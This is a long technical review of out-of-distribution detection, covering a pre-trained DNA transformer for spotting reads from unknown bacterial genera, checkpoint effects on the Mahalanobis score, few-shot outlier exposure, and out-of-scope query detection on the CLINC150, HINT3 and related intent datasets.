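The network is a transformer modelled on BERT, which researchers at Google developed for text in 2018. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in a sequence and updates every vector in each layer. To update the vector for one letter of a read, it takes a weighted average of information from all 250 positions, with weights that depend on their contents. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Fort and colleagues used six layers with eight heads each, and vectors of 512 numbers.

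For the pre-training, they hid 15% of the letters in each read, or about 37 of the 250, and trained the network to predict them from the rest. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the visible part of the read, the training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{d \in M} \log p(x_d \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

The LSTM used in the likelihood ratio predicted each letter only from the letters before it, but the transformer can use the letters on both sides. For example, if the pattern GATC is common in the training bacteria, the C helps to predict a hidden T just as the GA does. Unlike the LSTM's probabilities, however, the transformer's do not multiply to give the likelihood of the whole read, so it cannot simply replace the LSTM in the likelihood ratio. Fort and colleagues used the transformer as the starting point for a classifier.

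After 300,000 training steps, the network predicted 48.35% of the hidden letters correctly. Guessing would give 25%, and the LSTM had reached 45% on a different, harder task. DNA letters are difficult to predict from the surrounding sequence, partly because many single-letter changes don't alter the resulting protein.

For fine-tuning, Fort and colleagues averaged the vectors of all positions into one embedding per read and added a single linear layer with ten outputs, one for each genus. They then trained the whole network on the labelled reads for another 100,000 steps at a tenth of the earlier learning rate.

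### The gain from 66% to 77%

The comparison was with a convolutional network like the one from 2019, trained only on the labelled reads.

| | Convolutional network | Pre-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten known genera | 85.93% | 89.84% |
| MSP: AUROC | 65.84% | 73.53% |
| Mahalanobis score: AUROC | 64.75% | 77.49% |
| MSP: FPR95 | 89.79% | 85.39% |
| Mahalanobis score: FPR95 | 77.76% | 68.22% |

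Both scores improved, but the error rates at a strict threshold remained high. Based on the last figure in the table, a laboratory that wanted to catch 95% of the unknown reads would also discard 68% of the known ones. If 70% of the reads in a sample came from unknown bacteria, about 27% of the reads it kept would still be unknown. MSP hardly improved at this threshold, although its AUROC rose by almost eight points. Hearne, Refahi and colleagues report in *Improving genomic language model reliability under distribution shift* that later DNA models are also overconfident on unfamiliar sequences.

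The "66%" in the headline result is the AUROC of MSP with the convolutional network. Fort and colleagues describe it as the state of the art and credit it to Ren and colleagues' 2019 paper, but that paper reports higher scores for two other classifier-based methods (69.5% for an ensemble and 69.7% for ODIN) and for the likelihood ratio (75.5%). With the transformer, MSP reaches 73.53%, below the likelihood ratio, and the Mahalanobis score is two points above the likelihood ratio.

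That two-point comparison is reasonably fair. Both papers used the same ten known genera and the same sixty new ones. Fort and colleagues link to the smaller copy of the dataset, distributed with TensorFlow, but with 700,000 test reads, the difference in size should hardly affect the AUROC. The 2019 evaluation drew equal numbers of known and unknown reads, and the 2021 evaluation apparently did the same. Fort and colleagues list AUPRs of only 60% and 62% for the convolutional network, which fits an even mixture. In the full TensorFlow test set, six of every seven reads are unknown, so even random scores would have an AUPR of about 86% with unknown reads as the positive class. Both groups also used the sixty validation genera to adjust their methods, which for Fort and colleagues meant choosing the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to use in the final test.

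The convolutional baseline's accuracy on the known genera had risen from 81.6% in 2019 to 85.93%, and the AUROC of its Mahalanobis score had risen from 52.5% to 64.75%. The choice of checkpoint probably explains most of the increase in AUROC.

Fort and colleagues also repeated the analysis of genetic distance. With the convolutional network, distance from the nearest known genus explained 12% of the variation in AUROC across new genera for MSP and none for the Mahalanobis score. The relationship was clearer for both scores with the transformer. Unlike the convolutional network's embeddings, the transformer's seem to reflect how closely bacteria are related in a way that the Mahalanobis score can use.

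### Pre-training or a bigger network?

Besides being pre-trained, the transformer has six layers where the 2019 baseline had a single convolutional layer, and it can relate distant parts of a read directly. Fort and colleagues did not report results for the same transformer trained only on the labelled reads, so it is unclear how much of the Mahalanobis score's thirteen-point gain came from masked language modelling and how much from a more capable network.

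Their image experiments show that architecture can matter a great deal. They took several networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection of photographs, and fine-tuned each on CIFAR-100. At detecting CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis score reached 95.5% with a Vision Transformer, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and 95.3% with MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither attention nor convolution. It reached only 81.7% with BiT, a convolutional network, and 90.1% with a larger BiT. The pre-training data were the same in each case, so the differences must come from the size and design of the networks or from how they were trained.

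Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, applied the Mahalanobis score to a DNA transformer pre-trained by masked language modelling, before any fine-tuning, and got an AUROC of 48.46%, slightly worse than guessing. A small classifier trained on the same embeddings, with one example read from each new genus, reached about 75%, so the embeddings contained useful information that the distance to the class means did not capture.

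The composition of the pre-training data is also unclear. Fort and colleagues write that they added "unlabeled validation data" to the training reads to boost performance, and Ren, Fort and colleagues describe the data in almost the same words. The TensorFlow release has two validation sets, one with 100,000 reads from the ten known genera and one with 600,000 reads from the sixty validation genera. Neither paper specifies whether the pre-training used the first set or both.

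If it used only the first, pre-training included 10% more reads, all from the ten known classes. If it used both, pre-training included 70% more reads, and just over a third of the data came from genera outside those classes. None of those genera appear in the final test, so no test data would have leaked, but some are closely related to test genera. Cedecea and Raoultella, for example, belong to the same family as Lelliottia and Leclercia, the two test genera nearest to the known ones. A laboratory could legitimately pre-train on any unlabelled DNA it has, including reads from unnamed bacteria, but the result would then show the value of broad pre-training data as well as of masked language modelling on the known classes.

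### An early peak

The Mahalanobis result depends heavily on when training stops. Fort and colleagues selected the best checkpoint separately for each score, using known reads and reads from the validation genera, but they do not report how the other checkpoints performed. Ren, Fort and colleagues followed the Mahalanobis score through training and found that it rose at first and then fell.

| Network and moment in training | Accuracy on training reads | Accuracy on test reads | Mahalanobis AUROC |
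|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, step 50,000 | 88.59% | 82.20% | 66.19% |
| Convolutional network, step 500,000 | 99.96% | 85.71% | 53.10% |
| Transformer, early in fine-tuning | 82.62% | 83.97% | 77.49% |
| Transformer, end of fine-tuning | not reported | 89.84% | 55.87% |

The 77.49% that Fort and colleagues report is therefore an early peak, and it comes from a different checkpoint than the 89.84% accuracy listed beside it. When the network was best at detecting new genera, it misclassified 16% of the known reads, compared with 10% at the end of training, and it was less accurate than the fully trained convolutional network. A laboratory that wanted both results would have to keep both checkpoints and run every read through each.

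The convolutional network's final 53.10% is also close to the 52.5% that Ren and colleagues reported in 2019, when they did not list the Mahalanobis score among the methods they had tuned. The score may have done poorly in that comparison largely because they used a fully trained network.

The reported error bars don't reflect how much the result depends on the checkpoint. The standard deviation of the transformer's Mahalanobis AUROC over three runs was 0.04 points, but the difference between the early checkpoint and the last one was almost 22 points.

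It is uncertain why the score falls. Li and colleagues argue that classifiers need to learn only the features that separate their classes, and longer training may remove more of the other features. Overfitting could also contribute. By step 500,000, the convolutional network classified nearly all its training reads correctly but only 86% of the test reads. If training reads end up packed tightly around their class means, the covariance matrix will understate how far new reads from known genera normally fall from those means, so these reads would look unfamiliar too. This would also explain why MSP, which does not use the covariance matrix, stays stable, but neither paper tests the explanation. The transformer showed no sign of overfitting at its peak, since it was slightly more accurate on test reads than on training reads.

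The AUROC of MSP fell only from 73.53% at its best checkpoint to 72.02% at the end of fine-tuning. The Mahalanobis score is four points ahead of MSP when each is taken at its best checkpoint, but 16 points behind at the end. The relative Mahalanobis score, which Ren, Fort and colleagues introduced in the same paper, had an AUROC of 72.04% at the end.

### Choosing a checkpoint without unknown bacteria

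A laboratory with reads from only its ten known genera can measure accuracy on held-out reads from those genera, and would usually keep the checkpoint where this accuracy is highest. On this benchmark, that is a late checkpoint, where the Mahalanobis score is not much better than guessing. The laboratory could not detect this problem from the accuracy figures, because accuracy improves while detection gets worse.

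MSP would be the safer of the two scores for such a laboratory. The likelihood ratio might be safer still, because Ren and colleagues could tune it just as well with artificially mutated reads. If there had been no examples of unknown bacteria to help choose the checkpoint, their 2019 method would have beaten the pre-trained transformer with either standard score.

The laboratory could try to create its own unfamiliar inputs. It might fine-tune the transformer on eight of the ten genera, test detection on the other two, note when detection peaks, and then train on all ten for about as long. It could also use mutated reads in place of the withheld genera. Both ideas are plausible, but neither 2021 paper tested them, and two withheld genera may be a poor sample of the bacteria still to be discovered.

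A laboratory with reads from some unfamiliar genera is better placed to choose a checkpoint. Fort and colleagues chose theirs using genera from 2011 to 2016, and the choice carried over when they tested it on genera from later years. But a laboratory with labelled reads from sixty additional genera could also add those genera to its classifier or train a detector on them directly.

### Training on examples of the new genera

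Fort and colleagues tried the last of these options in a second experiment, which they call few-shot outlier exposure. Outlier exposure means training a detector with some known OOD examples, and "few-shot" means that only a handful are available. Earlier work had used large collections.

They computed embeddings with the transformer and trained a small network on top, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. In one version, this network had 70 outputs, ten for the known genera and sixty for the new ones. In the other, all the new genera shared an eleventh output. Either way, the familiarity score is the total probability of the $K = 10$ known genera:

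$$s_{\text{OE}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p(y=c \mid x)$$

A read that resembles both Escherichia and Salmonella can get a high score here even if the network gives the two genera similar probabilities, whereas MSP would rate the same read as less familiar.

A few examples would have almost no influence among a million known reads, so the training procedure repeats them. With $N_{\text{in}}$ known reads, $N_{\text{out}}$ examples and $O$ new classes, the number of repeats is

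$$\Gamma = \frac{N_{\text{in}}}{N_{\text{out}}} \cdot \frac{O}{K}$$

For a million known reads and one read from each of sixty new genera, this gives (1,000,000/60) × (60/10) = 100,000. Each new genus then has as much weight in training as each known one.

| Example reads per new genus | No fine-tuning, separate outputs | Fine-tuned, one shared output | Fine-tuned, separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
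| 1 | 74.95% | 84.36% | 82.21% |
| 2 | 76.01% | 84.81% | 83.74% |
| 5 | 77.67% | 86.54% | 85.94% |
| 10 | 79.00% | 87.02% | 86.49% |
| 100 | 82.17% | 87.94% | 88.49% |

The paper describes the gain as a rise from 76.73% to 88.48%. The higher figure matches, to within rounding, the result with 100 reads per genus, or 6,000 in all. The 86% in the paper's introduction is the result with ten reads per genus. The 76.73% figure does not appear in the detailed results and differs slightly from the 77.49% reported for the Mahalanobis score.

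Most of the improvement came from the first read per genus, which raised the AUROC to between 82% and 84%. A hundred reads per genus added only another four to six points. A bacterial genome typically has several million letters, so a 250-letter read covers less than a ten-thousandth of it. The detector must therefore have learned something more general than the stretches of DNA it had seen, either about each genus or about how the new genera as a group differ from the known ones.

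Knowing which new genus an example came from made little difference with the fine-tuned embeddings. The shared output did slightly better with up to ten examples, and the separate outputs did slightly better with a hundred, but several of these differences are within the variation between runs.

These results are not directly comparable with the 77.49%, because the examples came from the same sixty genera that the detector had to identify in the test. Dietzia, for instance, is no longer an unknown class once the network has trained on Dietzia reads and has a separate output for them. The task becomes classification with seventy classes, sixty of which have very few examples. Fort and colleagues did not report a test on truly new bacteria, which would take the examples from the 2011–2016 genera and measure detection on the later ones. Some of the gain would carry over to such a test if the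 detector mainly learned how new genera differ in general from the ten known ones, but little would if it learned to recognise sixty particular genera.

The method still has practical uses. Fort and colleagues intend it for teams that collect a few outliers to make a system safer, and for systems that developers retrain regularly with the outliers they have found. A laboratory that often finds human DNA or the same soil bacterium in its samples could train its detector to reject those sequences.

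### The same methods on photographs

Fort and colleagues obtained far better results with the same scores on images. Their best single model in the main comparison was a Vision Transformer with a convolutional first stage, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

| | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Known against new bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 91.71% | 89.84% |
| Mahalanobis score: AUROC | 96.23% | 77.49% |
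| Mahalanobis score: FPR95 | 18.73% | 68.22% |
| One example per OOD class: AUROC | 98.70% | 82.21% |
| Ten examples per OOD class: AUROC | 99.46% | 86.49% |

The two classifiers are about equally accurate on their own classes, but the image detector puts 4% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 23% for the DNA detector. The image detector also came closer to perfect with ten example photographs, one from each CIFAR-10 class, than the DNA detector did with 6,000 example reads.

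Longer fine-tuning had the opposite effect on images. When Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning a Vision Transformer early, at an accuracy of 88.7%, its Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 93.1%. With further training, accuracy rose to 91.0% and the AUROC to 95.5%. Choosing the most accurate checkpoint would therefore have worked well for the images but badly for the DNA.

Part of the gap probably comes from the pre-training data. ImageNet-21k has thousands of labelled categories, including CIFAR-10 classes such as cats, ships and trucks, so the image network had learned to distinguish many of the "unknown" classes before fine-tuning. The DNA network had learned from unlabelled reads, and none of the test genera were among its classes or in its described pre-training data.

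Labels alone do not explain the difference. Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned a Vision Transformer that had been pre-trained without labels, and it reached 88.8% with the Mahalanobis score. That is about four points below the early-stopped network of similar accuracy, but far above any DNA result without example reads. The remaining gap between the image and DNA results could reflect the greater variety of the photographs or the limited information in a 250-letter read.

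For images, the names of the unknown classes can be enough to detect them. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, can measure how well a photograph matches a written label. Fort and colleagues gave it the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, without any fine-tuning, and it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.5%. They then added the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the total probability of the CIFAR-100 names as the score, which raised the AUROC to 94.7%. For the SVHN house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. Somebody has to name the unfamiliar classes in advance, so the method can't be used for bacteria that nobody has discovered.

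## CLINC150 and the measurement of out-of-scope queries

The DNA benchmark took its unknown classes from a public archive, but dialogue researchers had no comparable collection of requests that a system could not handle. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to write some for *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). In the first tests on their dataset, CLINC150, a fine-tuned BERT caught only about half of the out-of-scope queries. Two years later, a fine-tuned BERT separated the same queries from in-scope ones with an AUROC of about 97%. The two results are compatible, and the choice of threshold probably explains most of the difference.

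### Writing requests that no intent covers

Larson and colleagues first asked workers what they would say to an artificial assistant about various topics, and sorted the answers by hand into intents. Other workers then rephrased queries or wrote what they would say in a given situation. This produced 22,500 in-scope queries, each matching one of 150 supported intents. The intents cover ten domains, such as banking, travel, kitchen and dining, and small talk, with fifteen intents in each.

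| | In-scope queries | Out-of-scope queries |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 15,000 (100 per intent) | 100 |
| Validation | 3,000 (20 per intent) | 100 |
| Test | 4,500 (30 per intent) | 1,000 |

Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries are workers' mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but matching none of them. The researchers collected the others by writing prompts on topics they found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, and used at most four queries from each prompt. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope. The rest matched a supported intent, so somebody who knew all 150 intents had to check every query.

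In-scope queries include "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" and "is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator". Out-of-scope queries include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". The contact request is close to a supported intent, since the assistant can send a text to mom but cannot create a contact for her.

The researchers put each worker's in-scope queries into a single split, so that a classifier couldn't do well on the test by recognising the habits of people whose phrasing it had already seen. They split the out-of-scope queries by prompt instead.

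CLINC150 also has three variants of its training data. "Small" has 50 queries per intent, "Imbalanced" has between 25 and 100, and "OOS+" has 250 out-of-scope training queries instead of 100.

### Three baselines and their recall

The first baseline treats "out of scope" as a 151st class and trains the classifier on examples of it. The second trains on the 150 intents alone and rejects a query if its MSP falls below a threshold. The third uses one classifier to decide whether a query is in scope and another to assign an intent to the queries that pass.

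The two-stage method needs many out-of-scope examples, and even OOS+ has only 250, compared with 15,000 in-scope queries. Larson and colleagues tried cutting the first stage's in-scope examples to 1,000 and, separately, adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples.

| Method and training data | Classifier | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, full data | BERT | 96.2% | 52.3% |
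| Threshold, full data | Word counts (linear classifier) | 88.2% | 18.0% |
| 151st class, full data | BERT | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| 151st class, OOS+ | BERT | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| 151st class, OOS+ | Rasa | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Two stages, fewer in-scope examples | BERT | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two stages, Wikipedia sentences | BERT | 96.0% | 40.4% |

The best recall, 66.0%, came from Rasa, a toolkit for building chat assistants, but its in-scope accuracy was almost six points below BERT's.

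Larson and colleagues chose recall because they considered a missed out-of-scope query the worse error. When the system misses one, the user gets a completely wrong response. After a false alarm, the system only asks the user to try again or explains what it can do. But a system that rejects every query has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without in-scope accuracy.

Unlike requests to transfer money, out-of-scope queries have nothing in common except that the system does not support them, so a hundred examples of the 151st class cover few of the possibilities. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, measured the effect of this on a group of intent datasets that included CLINC150. They trained a classifier with an extra class made up mainly of queries from intents they had withheld. It detected 92.8% of new queries from those withheld intents, but only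 32.7% of out-of-scope queries from other domains. Their method, which lowers the classifier's confidence when a query is far from its nearest training example, detected 80.8% and 71.4% respectively.

A threshold needs no out-of-scope training examples, but it gave erratic results when in-scope data were scarce. Rasa's recall with a threshold was 31.2% on the full data, 1.0% on Small and zero on Imbalanced.

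### How recall can be low when AUROC is high

BERT's recall of 52.3% was measured at a single threshold. Its in-scope accuracy at that threshold was 96.2%, and since rejecting an in-scope query counts as an error, BERT rejected at most 3.8% of in-scope queries. If we take 3.8% as the false positive rate, the ROC curve passes through 52.3% recall at that rate. The curve could rise steeply just beyond that point, and in the extreme case where it jumps straight to 100%, the AUROC would be 98.2%.

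Later results are close to that limit. Ren, Fort and colleagues reported an AUROC of 96.99% for a fine-tuned BERT using maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is essentially the score to which Larson and colleagues had applied a threshold. Detectors built on BERT's embeddings did slightly better.

A high AUROC is also easier to reach on this dataset than it may seem. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, reported several measures, including both versions of FPR95. The results below are for MSP with three classifiers: one that uses only which words occur in a query, a convolutional network, and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT pre-trained on more text.

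| Measure | Word counts | Convolutional network | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 91.5% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| AUPR, out-of-scope as positive class | 66.7% | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| In-scope queries rejected when catching 95% of out-of-scope ones | 31.7% | 26.4% | 11.6% |
| Out-of-scope queries accepted when accepting 95% of in-scope ones | 43.9% | 24.4% | 12.5% |

A classifier that ignores word order has an AUROC of 91.5%, but to catch 95% of out-of-scope queries it would have to reject almost a third of in-scope ones. RoBERTa, whose AUROC is less than six points higher, would reject only about one in nine in-scope queries at the same detection rate.

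The last row is the most useful for comparison with the 2019 results. When RoBERTa accepts 95% of in-scope queries, it detects 87.5% of out-of-scope ones. Larson and colleagues' BERT rejected somewhat fewer in-scope queries but missed almost half of the out-of-scope ones. RoBERTa is the stronger model, but a small change in the threshold can also change recall a great deal.

### A threshold tuned on the wrong mixture

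Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best validation score over all the intents, with "out of scope" counted as one more intent. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) points out what this does to recall. If $r$ is the number of out-of-scope queries divided by the number of in-scope ones, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \frac{\text{in-scope accuracy} + r \cdot \text{out-of-scope recall}}{1 + r}$$

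The validation set has 3,000 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope queries, so $r$ is about 0.033. One point of in-scope accuracy counts as much as thirty points of out-of-scope recall, because each amounts to thirty queries.

The table illustrates this with a hypothetical classifier. The last column applies the same error rates to the test set, where 1,000 of the 5,500 queries are out of scope.

| Threshold | In-scope correct, of 3,000 | Out-of-scope caught, of 100 | Overall accuracy, validation | Overall accuracy, test |
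|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,895 | 0 | 93.4% | 79.0% |
| Low | 2,880 | 50 | 94.5% | 87.6% |
| Medium | 2,850 | 75 | 94.4% | 91.4% |
| High | 2,790 | 90 | 92.9% | 92.5% |

On the validation set, the low threshold performs best, although it misses half of the out-of-scope queries, and having no threshold looks better than the high one. On the test set, the order reverses, and the high threshold is the best of the four options.

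The 2020 paper instead chose the threshold with the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall. With this threshold, its RoBERTa classifier had a recall of 90.2% and an in-scope accuracy of 92.9%. Recall was 38 points higher than the 2019 BERT's, and in-scope accuracy was about three points lower. The change of model may explain some of the gain in recall, but probably not the loss of accuracy, which a stricter threshold would produce.

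Equal weights do not suit every system either. If 5% of a bank's queries are out of scope and all errors are equally harmful, the medium threshold in the example is best. The high threshold is best only if missing an out-of-scope query is more than about two and a half times as harmful as an error on an in-scope one. Larson and colleagues' argument for recall suggests that missing an out-of-scope query is more harmful, but they counted both errors equally when tuning.

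The mix of in-scope and out-of-scope queries in the test set also affects precision. In the 2020 paper, with five training examples per intent, the precision of RoBERTa's rejections was 53.9% with all 150 intents and 92.5% with the fifteen banking intents. The detector was hardly better on the banking test, since in both tests its recall was above 90% and it rejected about 17% of in-scope queries. Precision was higher mainly because the banking test had 450 in-scope queries instead of 4,500, with the same 1,000 out-of-scope queries.

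### Treating some intents as unknown

Many researchers instead train detectors on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of CLINC150's intents and treat the rest as unknown. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) used this protocol in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* and added all 1,200 supplied out-of-scope queries to the test set. With 25% of the intents known, the test set has 1,140 known queries and 4,560 unknown ones.

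The usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated separately for known and unknown queries. Because the share of unknown queries varies so much, the first row below gives a point of comparison for F1 on unknown queries, the calculated score of a system that rejects every query. The other rows give results that Zawbaa and colleagues list for MSP, DA-ADB (which learns a boundary around each known intent) and their own system, DETER.

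| F1 on unknown queries | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| MSP | 59.3% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| DA-ADB | 93.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| DETER | 98.4% | 96.3% | 92.5% |

With 25% of intents known, a system that rejected every query would score 30 points higher than MSP, although it would answer no requests. MSP does badly partly because, in this comparison, it rejects a query only when the top probability is below 0.5, a threshold that is not adjusted to the data. A low F1 may therefore result from a poor threshold even if the underlying score ranks the queries well. The decline in the DA-ADB and DETER scores from left to right is also hard to interpret, because unknown queries become rarer as the number of known intents rises.

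DETER's figures need some caution. It is trained on artificial out-of-scope examples, some made by blending the embeddings of queries from different known intents and others taken from a collection of general questions. The paper describes the remaining intents as reserved for testing, but elsewhere it lists "unselected intents" among the out-of-scope examples for training and validation. If those are the intents in the test, the system had already seen them, and the result resembles the outlier-exposure experiment on DNA more than a test on new classes. The paper also reports two sets of results for 25% of the CLINC150 intents. The main table gives F1 scores of 92% on known queries and 98% on unknown ones, but the best results in the comparison of class weights are about 82% and 94%.

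Withheld intents are easier to use than the supplied queries because nobody has to write them or check that they are out of scope. But if the intents are chosen at random, the difficulty of the test depends on which ones are withheld. Queries about "bill due" are hard to detect as unknown when "bill balance" is a known intent, while requests for a joke are much easier to detect.

### Unsupported requests from the same domain

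In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) deliberately include the hard case of in-domain out-of-scope queries, such as asking a bank's assistant for a banking service it does not offer. They distinguish these from out-of-scope queries about another domain, such as asking the same assistant for a television programme. A bank's customers seem more likely to make in-domain queries.

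Zhang and colleagues first checked 100 of the supplied out-of-scope queries and found that only four related to banking and none to credit cards. Larson and colleagues had described their out-of-scope queries as often similar in topic to the in-scope ones. Both descriptions may be right, because Zhang and colleagues counted relevance to only two of the ten domains. The request to create a contact, for example, is far from banking but close to sending a text. The supplied queries are probably a mixture of near-OOD and far-OOD inputs for a classifier with all 150 intents, but nearly all of them are far-OOD for one that covers only banking.

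Zhang and colleagues then built tests from single domains. In each of CLINC150's banking and credit card domains, they kept ten of the fifteen intents and withheld the other five, which resembled some of the ten. They also withheld 27 randomly chosen intents from BANKING77, a separate dataset with 77 closely related banking intents. The table shows RoBERTa's results with five training examples per intent.

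| In-scope intents | Out-of-scope queries | In-scope accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (10) | Supplied | 83.8% | 97.0% | 92.9% |
| Banking (10) | Withheld, same domain | 83.8% | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Credit cards (10) | Supplied | 81.2% | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Credit cards (10) | Withheld, same domain | 64.5% | 86.8% | 63.3% |
| BANKING77 (50) | Supplied | 62.1% | 93.9% | 68.7% |
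| BANKING77 (50) | Withheld, same domain | 43.0% | 83.1% | 46.3% |

The two banking rows give the cleanest comparison because their in-scope accuracy is the same. Recall was almost 19 points lower when the unsupported requests were also about banking. Precision also fell, mostly because the test had only 350 withheld queries, compared with 1,000 supplied ones. With 1,000 of each, precision would have been about 91%.

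For credit cards, recall fell by only 10 points, but in-scope accuracy fell by 17. Zhang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each kind of out-of-scope query, using validation examples of that kind. For the withheld intents, the best threshold also rejected many more in-scope queries. A bank without such examples could not tune its threshold this way and might do worse.

Shared words do not seem to fully explain why the classifier confuses intents such as "bill due" and "bill balance", whose queries often contain "bill" and "pay". Zhang and colleagues hid the five words that such pairs shared most often, but the classifier still confused most of the pairs. It assigned one query about when to pay a water bill to "bill balance" with 84% confidence, even though "pay" and "bill" were hidden. The classifier apparently relies on more than a few keywords, or becomes confident for reasons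 that have little to do with what the query means.

### Errors in the labels

Some of the remaining errors on CLINC150 come from mislabelled queries, which were at the top of the list when Podolskiy and colleagues examined the mistakes of their best detector. For example, "Give me the weather forecast for today" is labelled out of scope, although the dataset has a weather intent. A question about the age of the actress Jennifer Aniston is labelled with the intent for asking the assistant how old it is.

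Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, found the same weather query and also the opposite error, out-of-scope queries with in-scope labels. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labeled "PIN change", and three queries about a lost school report card are labeled as reports of a lost bank card. They found these while studying the output of a prompted language model, which caught 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries and rejected 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones. Rejecting the report card queries counted as a mistake, although it was the better answer.

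Both groups examined cases where a system disagreed with the labels, which finds the most visible errors but does not give an overall error rate. Even a few errors matter when scores are this high. Mislabeling one ordinary request as out-of-scope can lower a good detector's AUROC by up to 0.1 percentage points, because that query is in one of every thousand comparisons. Ten such labels could account for a third of the gap between an AUROC of 97% and a perfect score.

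Podolskiy and colleagues' detector also made real mistakes. For example, it accepted a request to read a friend's text message because the dataset has an intent for texts, although that intent covers only sending them.

### Messages from real users

Crowd workers writing to an imagined assistant may write differently from customers who want help from a real one. For *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected the first messages that users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days. The chatbots served a mattress shop, a fitness supplement seller and an online gaming company. Specialists wrote the training queries, as they would for a new chatbot.

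Out-of-scope messages made up 42% of the mattress test set, 54% of the supplements set and 72% of the gaming set, compared with 18% of the CLINC150 test set. Many were about the company's own business, such as how it would deliver a mattress during a lockdown. All four commercial or open-source platforms tested mistook that question for a request to check whether the company delivered to a certain postcode. The researchers also marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out of scope. Some of those users may have wanted a supported service, in which case the shares overstate how often a new intent occurred.

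The best overall accuracy on each of the three sets was only in the low seventies. Even with a threshold so low that the systems rejected very few messages, the best in-scope accuracy was between 67% and 84%. Real messages contain slang and spelling mistakes, but the bots also had far less training data than CLINC150 provides. The mattress shop's bot, for example, had 328 queries for 21 intents. The labels were also less certain, as annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the messages, partly because some intents overlapped.

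Detection was also harder on HINT3. When Qian and colleagues used a classifier's top confidence as a familiarity score, the AUROC was 77.0% on their version of HINT3, compared with an average of 87.5% over all their datasets. Their own method reached 82.8% on HINT3 and averaged 92.6% overall. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) also used HINT3, along with 6,492 messages that real users had sent to a deployed system with 42 intents.

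Qian and colleagues also ran their method on a random 10% of live traffic for months before customers saw its output. For more than 85% of the queries, the top confidence differed by less than 10% from the previous system's. The comparison measured how much the new method would disrupt existing chatbots, which often use confidence to decide when to hand a conversation to a person. It did not measure recall, which would have required labeling the messages. IBM's platform rejects queries with a confidence below 0.2 by default, and few chatbot designers on the platform change that threshold.

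## Pre-trained text encoders and the effect of fine-tuning

Most of the better detectors for CLINC150 use an encoder, a network such as BERT or RoBERTa that turns a text into an embedding. Developers usually fine-tune it on the supported intents. In tests on other text datasets, fine-tuning made new classes from a familiar domain easier to detect but text from other domains harder to detect. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa separated newsgroup posts from CLINC150 queries perfectly, but its Mahalanobis score was barely better than guessing at separating news headlines in known categories from those in unknown ones.

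### Transformers and older text models

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared four pre-trained transformers with seven older models. They trained each model on SST-2, a set of short film reviews by critics, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The OOD texts, none of which appeared in training, came from five other collections: newsgroup posts, image captions, sentences from a translation dataset, and two sets of sentence pairs (RTE and SNLI). They used MSP as the familiarity score.

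| Classifier | Average AUROC | Reviews wrongly flagged when catching 95% of OOD texts |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | 83.1% | 42.5% |
| BERT Base | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| RoBERTa | 88.7% | 43.0% |

The paper describes many older models as "frequently worse than chance". Six of the 35 pairings of an older model with an OOD collection did score below chance (an AUROC under 50%), and four of those six involved newsgroup posts. The word-count model scored 17% on the newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about them than about real reviews. Only the LSTM with word2vec averaged below 50%.

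The amount of pre-training text does not explain the transformers' advantage. Word2vec and GloVe give each word a fixed vector learned from a large collection of text, and GloVe's collection had about 840 billion words and symbols, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the text and the pre-training task may matter, but they did not test whether either affects detection.

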